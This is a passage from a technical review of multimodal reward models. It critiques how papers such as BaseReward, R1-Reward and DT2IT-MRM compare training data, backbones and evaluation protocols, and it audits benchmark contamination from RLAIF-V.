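The penalty, weighted by λ, is smallest when the two scores are equal and opposite. Accuracy generally fell when λ was raised from 0 to 0.1. The penalty limits how far the scores for one prompt can shift up or down together, but this test could not detect that benefit because such shifts don't change pairwise accuracy.

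The other addition, length normalisation, divides each score by log(length + 1) to counter a preference for long answers. It gave no improvement. The formula penalises length only when scores are positive. If answers of lengths 10 and 100 both have a raw score of 2, their adjusted scores are 0.83 and 0.43, so the shorter answer ranks higher. If both raw scores are −2, the adjusted scores are −0.83 and −0.43, and the longer answer ranks higher. The result is a reason to avoid this formula, but it is little evidence about other ways of handling length, such as Zang and colleagues' method of dropping training pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one.

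### Training data

The largest differences in the study came from the data. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With images** | | | | | |
| MMPR v1.2 | 2 million | 78.7% | 69.8% | 64.1% | Yes |
| R1-Reward data | 200,000 | 75.6% | 67.9% | 89.4% | Yes |
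| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2% | 65.3% | 72.4% | Yes |
| Omni-Align | 120,000 | 46.0% | 30.4% | 61.8% | No |
| MMIF | 22,000 | 43.2% | 37.0% | 64.9% | No |
| **Text only** | | | | | |
| Olmo-2 | 378,000 | 59.8% | 71.4% | 80.0% | Yes |
| Tulu-3 | 65,000 | 55.1% | 70.1% | 78.8% | Yes |
| Ultra-Hard | 63,000 | 56.1% | 68.4% | 82.3% | Yes |
| Others (WildChat and more) | 63,000 | 65.6% | 71.4% | 84.7% | Yes |
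| Ultra-All | 300,000 | 57.1% | 71.1% | 82.3% | No |
| SHP | 348,000 | 35.9% | 55.9% | 68.2% | No |

(Another table in the paper gives 61.7% instead of 67.9% for the R1-Reward data. The category scores support 67.9%.)

Text-only preference datasets worked surprisingly well. Reward models trained on the four that Zhang and colleagues kept scored between 68.4% and 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, about as well as those trained on the best image datasets. The backbone could already interpret images, so it only had to learn from the text pairs what makes one answer better than another. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the datasets' safety and mathematics content.

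The bias pairs explain only part of this result. The model trained on the R1-Reward data scored only 38.2% on them, while the one trained on Tulu-3 scored 94.7%. Without the bias pairs, the R1-Reward data scores highest, at 71.5%. The four text-only datasets score between 67% and 70%, still above MMPR, which falls to about 65%.

Text pairs helped much less with hallucination, where the answer depends on details of the image. The text-only models scored about 58% to 63% on that part of VL-RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for RLAIF-V and 95.5% for MMPR, though some of the benchmark's pairs come from RLAIF-V.

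These runs use each dataset alone, so they don't show how much it adds to a mixture. The paper does not compare an image-only mixture with the same mixture plus text on the multimodal benchmarks. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose 8B generative model fell from 75.9% to 68.8% on VL-RewardBench without its text stage. That stage also first trained the model to write out its reasoning, so the loss of the text pairs may not explain the whole drop.

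The datasets also differ greatly in size, which makes it hard to separate the effects of quality and quantity. Ultra-All and Ultra-Hard allow a partial comparison because they come from the same source. Ultra-Hard keeps only the pairs whose answers differ most in score. It has about a fifth as many pairs as Ultra-All and did nearly as well, so Zhang and colleagues kept it.

*DT2IT-MRM* compares datasets at equal size. To build its own preference data, the team had one model write all the candidate answers to a prompt, so that style would not give away the better one. GPT-5.2 then scored the answers with access to a reference answer, once side by side and once separately, and the team kept only the pairs it ranked the same way both times. The accuracies below pool all pairs from the three benchmarks.

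| Training pairs | Existing dataset | Accuracy | New data at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | MM-RLHF | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 83,000 | RLAIF-V | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| 317,000 | VLFeedback | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| 337,000 | MMPR v1.2 | 65.9% | 78.7% |

Increasing the number of new pairs from 50,000 to 317,000 added only 1.4 points, while the choice of dataset changed the score by 5 to 13 points. MMPR did worst, yet it supplies about 2 million of *BaseReward*'s 2.8 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not test a smaller share of MMPR, so their recipe may use far more of it than necessary.

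### Backbone and size

| Backbone | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 67.0% | 52.7% | 77.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | 73.8% | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.8% | 67.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.1% | 66.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.8% | 67.1% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.8% | 70.5% | 92.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Qwen-VL is the better family for multimodal judgment and InternVL for text. In their multimodal average, Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads InternVL3-8B by 80.2% to 72.1%. Half of that average comes from MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has 170 pairs, because its pairwise accuracy and Acc+ are both included. On Multimodal RewardBench, by far the largest of the three benchmarks in the average, InternVL3-8B is slightly ahead.

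The ranking of the backbones also changes with the training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained both backbones on the seven datasets they kept, the two tied on VL-RewardBench at 79.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench, 72.6% to 66.7%. A ranking based on one training dataset may not hold for another.

Zhang and colleagues also report diminishing returns from model size. The pattern is clear for InternVL3, which improves a lot from 1B to 2B but little from 2B to 8B. For Qwen2.5-VL, it depends on the benchmark. Going from 3B to 7B adds 8.7 points on VL-RewardBench and going from 7B to 32B adds 3.0, but on Multimodal RewardBench the same steps add 0.9 and 3.4. The main argument for a 7B model is therefore its lower cost. They did not test backbones of 72B or more.

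One recommendation is to use a separate reward model, built from a language model, for text-only prompts. Adding image pairs to the training data did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text benchmarks, and language models of similar size outperformed it after training on the same text pairs.

### Combining several models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two models trained on the seven datasets. One weighted each model by its accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs, another weighted each by its average margin between chosen and rejected answers on the same pairs, and the third took a plain average.

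| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 79.9% | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| InternVL3-8B alone | 79.9% | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 81.4% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Weighted by margin | 81.4% | 71.0% | 88.8% |
| Plain average | 83.4% | 71.5% | 92.9% |

The plain average did best of the three and needs no held-out data, but a model with wider margins has more influence on it. If one model scores the first answer higher by 0.5 and the other scores the second higher by 2, the average favors the second answer. On Multimodal RewardBench, every ensemble did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone. An ensemble is a poor baseline for single models because it requires running two models.

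### How much one run can show

Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but some settings appear more than once in the paper, with different scores. The default model gets 76.5% on VL-RewardBench in the test of reward heads and 79.8% in the test of backbones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the seven datasets gets 79.9% in the ensemble test and 82.2% as the finished model. The paper doesn't explain these differences, and some may come from tuning. Still, they suggest that a gap of two or three points between single runs is weak evidence that one setting is better.

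Some of the reported differences are large. Training on preference pairs helps, since even the simplest generative model gained 12.5 points over the untrained judge. The choice of dataset can change VL-RewardBench accuracy by more than 40 points, and some datasets are not worth using alone. The advantages of SiLU over Tanh (1.7 points) and of 32B over 7B on VL-RewardBench (3.0 points) are too small to settle with one run each. The gain from the two-layer head looked larger, but it nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues repeated the test. Zhang and colleagues also chose their settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, which tends to favour settings that scored well by chance.

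### The finished model and its challengers

The final recipe is short:

- **Model:** Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a two-layer SiLU head
- **Loss:** plain Bradley-Terry, with no extra terms
- **Data:** 2.8 million pairs from the seven datasets, about a fifth of them text-only
- **Training:** batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the best of four values tried
- **Hardware:** 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs

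The results below are shares of all pairs, as each model's developers report them.

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 71.9% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| BaseReward | 82.2% | 72.8% | 91.8% |
| BaseReward, ensemble with a Qwen2-VL-7B version | 84.4% | 73.6% | 92.9% |
| DT2IT-MRM (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 82.5% | 77.7% | 91.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

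BaseReward beats R1-Reward on two benchmarks but loses by 9.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to a lack of coding data. Coding is the largest single cause, but it accounts for only 3.6 of the 9.4 points. BaseReward also trails by about 12 points on general correctness, 9 on general preference and 18 on bias. If the rerun of R1-Reward in *DT2IT-MRM* is more accurate, BaseReward may not trail on this benchmark at all.

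*DT2IT-MRM* also disputes BaseReward's reported numbers. BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench are 68.6% for general instructions, 92.2% for hallucination and 81.8% for reasoning. With 181, 749 and 317 pairs in those categories, accuracy across all pairs should be about 86%, but the reported figure is 82.2%. The macro accuracy of 80.9% matches the category scores. The mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, and nobody outside the team can easily find out, because Zhang and colleagues have not released the model and some of the training data is unavailable. This is a serious drawback in a baseline, since other teams can copy its scores but can't run it on new tests.

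Some later papers leave out BaseReward altogether. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same backbone on 321,000 pairs whose labels three large models had all agreed with. Their more elaborate head scores an answer on 21 criteria, such as object counting or geometry, and combines the three most relevant to the prompt. The model judged 73.1% of all pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench, almost the same as the 73.0% they list for Skywork-VL-Reward, an ordinary scalar model. Their table for that benchmark omits BaseReward, whose reported score is 9 points higher.

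*DT2IT-MRM* offers the strongest alternative recipe. It keeps the scalar model and the Bradley-Terry loss but uses a linear head and 929,000 pairs, a third as many as BaseReward. With the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B backbone, it roughly matches BaseReward on two benchmarks and leads by 4.9 points on Multimodal RewardBench. BaseReward has higher macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench, 80.9% to 75.8%.

The new recipe includes cleaning existing datasets. Several reward models vote on each pair, and the team reverses the labels that the vote most strongly contradicts. The team's own reward model then checks the pairs, and other vision-language models relabel those where its prediction differs from the label. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the backbone, adding five existing datasets without cleaning lowered accuracy over the three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding the cleaned versions raised it to 80.5%.

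## What makes a comparison between reward models fair?

The best model in *DT2IT-MRM* scores 80.5% on the pooled pairs of three benchmarks, and BaseReward scores 75.2%. *DT2IT-MRM* presents this as evidence of data efficiency, because its model used about 35% as many training pairs as BaseReward. But the model also has a newer backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B. The version with BaseReward's backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, works out to about 79%, so the newer backbone accounts for roughly 1.5 of the 5.3 points. Few papers report enough results to make even this rough estimate.

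### Data and backbone

Recent reward models differ widely in the amount of training data they used. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 190,000 pairs, while BaseReward used 2.8 million.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Backbone | VL-RewardBench (all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 190,000 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% |
| R1-Reward | 200,000 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.9% |
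| VL-MDR (Chen and colleagues) | 321,000 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 929,000 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.5% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Over 1 million | InternLM-XComposer2.5 | 65.8% |
| BaseReward | 2.8 million | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.2% |

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang and colleagues also claim data efficiency because their model beat IXC-2.5-Reward with at most a fifth as many pairs. The backbones differ here too, and the pair count leaves out the reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for R1-Reward. GPT-4o also helped Skywork-VL Reward by rewriting chosen answers that an earlier reward model had given low scores.

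The R1-Reward paper also has a matched comparison, which should be more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar model with a two-layer head on the same backbone and 200,000 pairs as R1-Reward. It judged only 56.4% of the VL-RewardBench pairs correctly, and they concluded that a traditional reward model performs poorly with so little data. Four months later, *BaseReward*, which has the same first author, reported 76.5% for what looks like the same model. Both papers also trained a critic-based model on this data, and its macro accuracy differed by only about 2 points between them, so the first scalar model was probably badly trained. R1-Reward leads that model by 15.5 points on this benchmark but trails the stronger version by 4.6.

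Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, give a better example of matching. They train two models, a generator and a critic, to discuss which of two answers is better. Every trained baseline used a Qwen3-VL backbone of the same size as their models and the same 39,369 training pairs. On average over seven test sets, the generator beat its untrained backbone by 8.1 points at 2 billion parameters, 3.3 at 4 billion and 4.8 at 8 billion. The critic beat an ordinary scalar model at the smallest size but was less accurate at the other two, which readers could easily have missed if the paper had compared it only with older published models.

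### The backbone as an untrained judge

The baseline that papers most often omit is the same model used as a judge without reward training. Without it, readers can't tell how much the reward training added. The R1-Reward paper lists more than 15 other models on VL-RewardBench, including several with 72 billion parameters or more, but omits its own base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The BaseReward paper tests its base model in an early experiment but leaves it out of the final results.

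Including the backbone doesn't settle the matter, because its score depends heavily on who runs it. Four papers give these results for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VL-RewardBench:

| Source | All pairs | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 48.0% | 49.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues (*BaseReward*) | Not given | 53.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Not given | 66.7% |

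The model is the same in each case, so the 30-point range must come from the prompt, the sampling, the number of votes or the treatment of unreadable verdicts. VL-MDR and Skywork-VL Reward both score 73.1% on all pairs, but VL-MDR gained 41 points over the untrained score in its own paper, while Skywork-VL Reward gained 25 over the untrained score in its own. On macro accuracy, VL-MDR gained 35 points over Chen and colleagues' figure for the backbone, but only 5 over Yang and colleagues' figure.

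A weak untrained judge is no better a baseline than a weak trained model. Developers should write the untrained backbone's prompt as carefully as their own model's, and publish the backbone's prompt.

### A linear probe on a frozen backbone

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained only a linear head, called a linear probe, on a frozen backbone, so their method is a useful test of what reward training adds.

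The image, the question and the answer pass once through a frozen Qwen3-VL model. At a chosen layer, each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The method averages these lists over the answer to get h, and the score is a weighted sum:

s = w · h

Training changes only the weights w.

The training data starts from 70,000 captions of web images. Each real caption is the chosen answer, and a program edits it to make the rejected one. In the smaller of the paper's two sets of pairs, 65% of the edits replace words for things like colour, number or position, 17% replace the end of the caption with the end of another, 10% reorder the sentences and drop some, and 8% substitute the caption of another image. A single processor core can make 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

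The loss is a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss. Training takes eight pairs at a time and compares each of the eight chosen captions with all eight rejected ones:

loss = (1/64) × Σᵢ Σⱼ −log σ( 0.1 × (sᵢ(chosen) − sⱼ(rejected)) )

Eight of these 64 comparisons pair a caption with its own edited copy, and the other 56 pair a caption with the edited caption of a different image.

Li and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why they edit captions instead of only borrowing them from other images. Suppose that a caption has a topic t and is either correct or incorrect, and that a share η of captions is correct whatever the topic. If every rejected caption comes from another image, the best possible score is the logarithm of how much more common the caption is with this image than in general. For a correct caption, that ratio is

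(p(t | image) × η) / (p(t) × η) = p(t | image) / p(t).

For an incorrect caption, 1 − η replaces η and cancels in the same way, so the score identifies the right topic but is the same for correct and incorrect captions on that topic.

Now suppose that each edit keeps the topic and switches the caption between correct and incorrect. The original is the better one with probability η. If Δ is the score of the correct version minus that of the incorrect one, the expected loss is

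η × (−log σ(Δ)) + (1 − η) × (−log σ(−Δ)),

which is lowest where σ(Δ) = η, or Δ = log(η / (1 − η)). If 90% of the original captions are correct, Δ is about 2.2. The model learns to prefer correct captions even though a tenth of its labels are wrong.

The experiments give modest support for this. When the team trained all the parameters of a 2-billion-parameter model on borrowed captions alone, the model judged 99% of such pairs correctly but scored only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. With edited captions, it scored 58.2% on that benchmark.

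### What the probe beats

The abstract highlights the comparison between the largest probe and GPT-4o.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench (all pairs) | VL-RewardBench (macro) | Multimodal RewardBench (released pairs) | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B probe | 72.4% | 64.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 62.4% | 72.8% | 59.7% |
| 32B backbone as a prompted judge | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 64.6% |

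The probe's 6.6-point lead over GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench comes entirely from hallucination pairs, where it scores 81.0% and GPT-4o scores 67.6%. GPT-4o is ahead on general instructions (49.1% to 47.5%) and reasoning (70.5% to 66.3%). The probe's lead shrinks to 2.5 points on macro accuracy, which weights the three categories equally. The probe was trained on captions with altered facts, so it makes sense that it does best on hallucination pairs.

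The untrained backbone beats the probe on MMRB2, and Li and colleagues call it the stronger reference. On the other two benchmarks, their untrained comparator is a log-likelihood judge, which picks the answer to which the backbone assigns a higher probability. Such judges score between 52.5% and 57.0% on VL-RewardBench, so a probe can beat them without matching the same backbone's score when it writes out a verdict.

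The probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute to train, about a thousandth of what full fine-tuning takes, according to the paper. That figure excludes running the backbone over the training pairs, which both methods require.

Li and colleagues also compared edited captions with pairs from RLAIF-V, using 15,000 pairs of each and a frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone. The probe trained on edited captions scored 3 to 4 points higher on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench and 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench. But the two datasets had the same number of pairs, not the same amount of text. The edited captions are 2.4 times as long, so their probe was trained on 6.1 million answer tokens and the RLAIF-V probe on 2.6 million.

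The amount of training data may not explain the gap, since training on four times as many edited pairs barely changed the scores, but nobody has run the same check on RLAIF-V. The probe trained on RLAIF-V got only 55.1% of held-out RLAIF-V pairs right, so it had hardly learned to predict that dataset's labels.

Even the probes in the main results were not all trained on the same data. Those on the 2- and 8-billion-parameter backbones used 60,000 pairs, while those on the 4- and 32-billion-parameter backbones used 15,000. The 2-billion-parameter backbone's probe scored 2.6 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench when trained on the smaller set, so the results may understate how much the largest backbone helps.

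### Old commercial judges

GPT-4o is a convenient comparator because the benchmarks' own papers give its scores, but it is old. *BaseReward*, from September 2025, compares its model with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues still use GPT-4o as their reference point in October 2026.

By then, GPT-4o was far behind newer judges. In Hu and colleagues' MMRB2 results, GPT-5 averages 72.2% over the four tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 76.3%. A reward model that matches GPT-4o on this benchmark is more than 12 points behind GPT-5.

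An old judge still lets readers compare results from different years, as long as a recent one appears beside it. *DT2IT-MRM* includes GPT-5.2, which is especially useful because GPT-5.2 also scored the answers in the reward model's training data, so readers can check whether the reward model outperforms the model it learned from.

### Answer order, votes and unreadable verdicts

Pairwise judges often lean towards the first or second answer. Suppose that a judge recognises the better answer in 40% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the other 60%. Its score depends on how the test orders the answers:

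| Test procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer always first | 100% |
| Chosen answer always second | 40% |
| Average over both orders | 70% |
| Correct only if right in both orders | 40% |

The dispute over R1-Reward shows why the order of the answers matters. Zhang and colleagues balanced the order in its training data, but according to *DT2IT-MRM* they always put the chosen answer first in the test. *BaseReward* describes R1-Reward as highly sensitive to the order of the answers and to the prompt. Zou and colleagues average over both orders, which removes any advantage from favoring one position. Requiring the right verdict in both orders is stricter, and random guessing then scores 25%, so scores from the two procedures aren't comparable.

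Scalar models don't have this problem, but the input format still affects them. Li and colleagues trained their probes with the question in the user's turn and the answer in the assistant's turn. Putting both in the user's turn lowered scores by 2 to 3 points on the reasoning task of MMRB2, and by 5 to 9 points on the part of that task where all answers are text.

Repeated sampling can considerably improve a generative model's accuracy. With a majority vote over 15 verdicts instead of one, R1-Reward rises from 71.9% to 76.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 80.6% to 86.5% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Voting doesn't help a deterministic scalar model, which returns the same score each time, so a comparison should report the generative model's single-verdict score and the extra compute used for voting. Voting can also favour the models that R1-Reward is compared with. VL-RewardBench takes the majority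 of five verdicts from GPT-4o, while R1-Reward's main result uses one.

The R1-Reward paper also reports a measure that counts a pair as correct if any of the 15 verdicts is right. Because each pair has only two options, 15 coin tosses would include at least one right answer 99.997% of the time. The model's score of close to 100% is therefore almost no evidence of good judgment, although Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the model could potentially classify every pair correctly.

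How a test treats unreadable verdicts also affects the score. If 20% of a judge's verdicts are unreadable and 75% of the rest are right, the judge scores 60% when unreadable verdicts count as errors and 75% when the test drops them. Zou and colleagues count them as errors. This seems right, since a reward model that returns no verdict is no use in training, but papers should also report how many verdicts were unreadable.

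Some published baselines seem to have a problem of this kind. *R1-Reward* and *BaseReward* both list SliME, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, at 17.1% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Random guessing would score 50%, and nobody filtered the pairs for difficulty. The low score is probably due to unreadable verdicts or a strong bias towards one answer position, rather than a judge that reliably picks the worse answer.

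### Scores that change between papers

*R1-Reward* and *BaseReward* report a macro accuracy of 70.0% for IXC-2.5-Reward on VL-RewardBench. Wang and colleagues ran the model themselves and got 68.6%, and Chen and colleagues list almost the same figure. Accuracy over all pairs was instead higher in the rerun, at 66.3% compared with 65.8%. Differences this small can still change a ranking. Skywork-VL Reward, with a macro accuracy of 69.0%, beats IXC-2.5-Reward by 0.4 points in the rerun but would lose by 1.0 point against the older figure.

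In other cases, a model's reported overall score doesn't match its category scores. Wang and colleagues give InternVL3-8B 57.0% on all pairs, but their category scores for it imply about 51%, which is what Chen and colleagues report. R1-Reward's category scores imply about 77% on all pairs, but its paper reports 71.9%. BaseReward's results have a similar mismatch. The R1-Reward and BaseReward papers share several authors, so the same fault in the evaluation code may have caused both mismatches.

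GPT-4o has three correct scores on Multimodal RewardBench: 71.5% on the full set, 72.8% on the released pairs, and 70.8% as an average over seven categories. Mixing these scores in one table can create or erase a lead of 2 points.

Percentages cause more confusion. *BaseReward* reports a 23.32% improvement in Acc+ over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The scores are 65.22% and 80.43%, so the improvement is 15.2 percentage points, and 23.32% is that difference divided by the older score. The scores correspond to 30 and 37 prompts out of 46, which makes the gain seven prompts. Other headline gains are relative too:

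| New model and test | Earlier score | New score | Gain as reported | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward, VL-RewardBench | 65.8% (IXC-2.5-Reward) | 71.9% | 9.3% | 6.1 |
| R1-Reward, Multimodal RewardBench | 71.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 82.2% | 14.3% | 10.3 |
| BaseReward, VL-RewardBench | 71.9% (R1-Reward) | 82.2% | 14.2% | 10.2 |
| BaseReward, MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 82.0% (MM-RLHF-Reward-7B) | 91.8% | 11.9% | 9.8 |
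| DT2IT-MRM, Multimodal RewardBench | 72.8% (BaseReward) | 79.3% | About 9% | 6.5 |

The abstract of *R1-Reward* gives its gain on VL-RewardBench as 8.4% instead of 9.3%. The 8.4% figure roughly matches the gain over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 66.3%. The gain over Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored higher at 67.2%, would be 7.0%, or 4.7 points. On macro accuracy, R1-Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward by only 1.4 points.

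Relative gains are valid, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of denominator. BaseReward's gain on VL-RewardBench is 14% relative to the old accuracy and 36% relative to the old error rate. Papers also use "%" for both relative gains and percentage points. When Wang and colleagues write that their model beats IXC-2.5-Reward by 2.0% on a text benchmark, they mean 2.0 points. Reporting gains in percentage points, alongside both scores, avoids this ambiguity.

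### Choosing settings on the test

BaseReward's final scores are partly due to luck, because Zhang and colleagues chose its reward head and training data using the same benchmarks. If seven reward heads were equally good and random error moved each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of the seven scores would be about 2.7 points too high on average.

Luck matters less for the choice of datasets, where the differences were far larger. But selecting datasets by benchmark score favours data that resembles the benchmarks. Such data may well be good in general, though only a test that wasn't used in the selection can show this.

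Li and colleagues chose the probe's layer on Multimodal RewardBench, which they treated as development data, and kept VL-RewardBench and MMRB2 for testing. Probes trained only on word substitutions scored 2.8 to 3.4 points higher on VL-RewardBench than probes trained on the recipe's mixed edits, but the main results still use the mixed edits. This suggests that they didn't use VL-RewardBench scores to choose the training edits. Choosing the layer this way requires some human preference labels, as the abstract acknowledges.

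Held-out training pairs would have been a poor substitute for a development benchmark. When Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate and other settings, every resulting model got at least 99.5% of the pairs right on data like its training data, so the scores were too close together to guide a choice. Researchers can use a separate preference benchmark instead, provided that they don't later count its score as evidence that the model generalises.

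### Judging a recipe as a whole

Someone who needs a reward model may reasonably object to this matching. They want the most accurate model they can afford, regardless of whether the accuracy comes from the backbone, the data or the loss. Better data is also a legitimate contribution, and requiring *DT2IT-MRM* to use the same data as competing models would remove most of what the paper offers.

Matching settings can also make a comparison unfair, because a shared setting may favor one side. In the comparison between edited captions and RLAIF-V, both backbones were frozen. When Li and colleagues trained the whole backbone on the same RLAIF-V pairs, accuracy on the five development categories rose from 54.4% to 61.3%, about 3 points above the best probe trained on edited captions. Edited captions look like the better data with a frozen backbone, but a developer who can train the whole backbone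 might do better with RLAIF-V.

This defence works for claims about which model to use, but not for claims about what caused a gain, such as reasoning, a new head or cleaner data. Causal claims need a comparison in which little else changes and each side is reasonably tuned. The defence also doesn't justify differences in protocol, such as answer order and vote counts, because these are part of the test, not the recipe. *DT2IT-MRM* supports both kinds of claim better than most papers because it reports its best system and a version with BaseReward's backbone.

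## Has the reward model already seen the test?

Even if two reward models share a backbone and a test procedure, comparing them is unfair if one trained on part of the benchmark. This overlap between training and test data is called contamination, and it can be unintentional. Multimodal preference data is expensive, so benchmark builders and reward-model developers draw on the same few public datasets. Five of VL-RewardBench's seven sources are public preference datasets, and the pairs copied into the benchmark are still in those datasets.

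### Which sources appear in the training data

| Source | Benchmark that uses it | R1-Reward's training data | BaseReward's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | VL-RewardBench (hallucination) | Yes | Yes, from two datasets |
| POVID | VL-RewardBench (hallucination) | Yes | Yes, through the R1-Reward data |
| RLHF-V | VL-RewardBench (hallucination) | Not listed | Unclear |
| VLFeedback | VL-RewardBench (general) | Yes | Yes, through the R1-Reward data |
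| WildVision | VL-RewardBench (general) | Yes | Yes, through the R1-Reward data |
| MM-RLHF | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Yes | Yes, through the R1-Reward data |

The R1-Reward data consists of about 106,000 pairs from MM-RLHF and 100,000 of the roughly 183,000 pairs in RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision. If Zhang and colleagues sampled those four datasets at random and removed nothing, each pair in them had about a 55% chance of being in the training set. BaseReward trained on all of the R1-Reward data and on a separate set of 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs.

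The entry for RLHF-V is unclear. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues name RLHF-V as a source of the R1-Reward data but cite the RLAIF-V paper, and the list in *R1-Reward* includes RLAIF-V but not RLHF-V, so they probably meant RLAIF-V.

MM-RLHF-Reward-7B has a less direct connection to VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues took some of MM-RLHF's prompts from VLFeedback and collected new answers to them, so the model may have seen some of VL-RewardBench's prompts with different answers. That can't have helped much, since the model got only 45% of the general pairs right.

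Shared sources make contamination possible but don't prove it, because developers can remove the test pairs before training. The papers give little sign that they did. *R1-Reward* describes the overlap with Multimodal RewardBench as minimal, without giving a count or a method, and makes no such claim about the other two benchmarks. *BaseReward* reports no overlap check for any of its datasets, including MMPR, the largest. *MM-RLHF* explains how the team sampled the 170 pairs in MM-RLHF-RewardBench from the training dataset, but not whether they then removed them from it.

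### An audit of RLAIF-V

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published an overlap count in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They compared every training image with every test image using a 256-bit difference hash, which shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey values and uses each bit to record which of two neighbouring cells is brighter. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about half of the bits, and the team counted two pictures as near-duplicates if they differed in at most 10. The method catches resized and recompressed copies but can miss cropped or mirrored ones. The team also looked for prompts that matched exactly.

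RLAIF-V overlapped with 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs (26%), but with only 18 of the 4,711 released pairs in Multimodal RewardBench. The team's own training set of edited captions shared no images or prompts with VL-RewardBench, so a model trained on it can serve as an uncontaminated comparison.

Li and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of the overlapping pairs right, while models that had never seen RLAIF-V got 60% to 64%. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the 921 clean pairs. Li and colleagues give fuller results for three reward models, each with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 15,000 training pairs. The last column below follows from the other two.

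| Training data | Backbone | All 1,247 pairs | 921 clean pairs | 326 overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited captions (single-word edits) | Frozen | 70.9% | 74.7% | 60% |
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 66.0% | 67.2% | 63% |
| RLAIF-V | Trained | 73.5% | 72.7% | 76% |

The model fine-tuned on RLAIF-V beats the edited-caption model by 2.6 points on the full benchmark but trails it by 2.0 on the clean pairs, a gap small enough to be chance. A reader who saw only the full scores would have picked RLAIF-V as the better training data.

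A contamination check needs a model that wasn't trained on the overlapping pairs, to show how hard they are without prior exposure. The edited-caption model is about 15 points less accurate on the overlapping pairs than on the clean ones, so the overlapping pairs are harder. The fine-tuned model is only about 3 points more accurate on the overlapping pairs than on the clean pairs, so the problem would be easy to miss by looking at that model alone.

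The frozen model trained on RLAIF-V gained little or nothing from the overlap. A linear head on a frozen backbone has little capacity to memorise individual pairs. Contamination seems to matter more when a developer trains the backbone, as Zhang and colleagues did for R1-Reward and BaseReward.

In their audit, Li and colleagues describe matching images and prompts but not answers, so the 326 pairs may not be identical to pairs in RLAIF-V. They also don't make clear whether a pair had to match on both image and prompt, or whether they searched all of RLAIF-V or only the 15,000 pairs used for training. If they searched all of it, the fine-tuned model may not have been trained on many of the matches, and some of its advantage would have to come from RLAIF-V's general style. Still, an advantage of about 16 points on the overlapping pairs and none on the rest is hard to explain unless the shared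 material had some effect.

### BaseReward's hallucination scores

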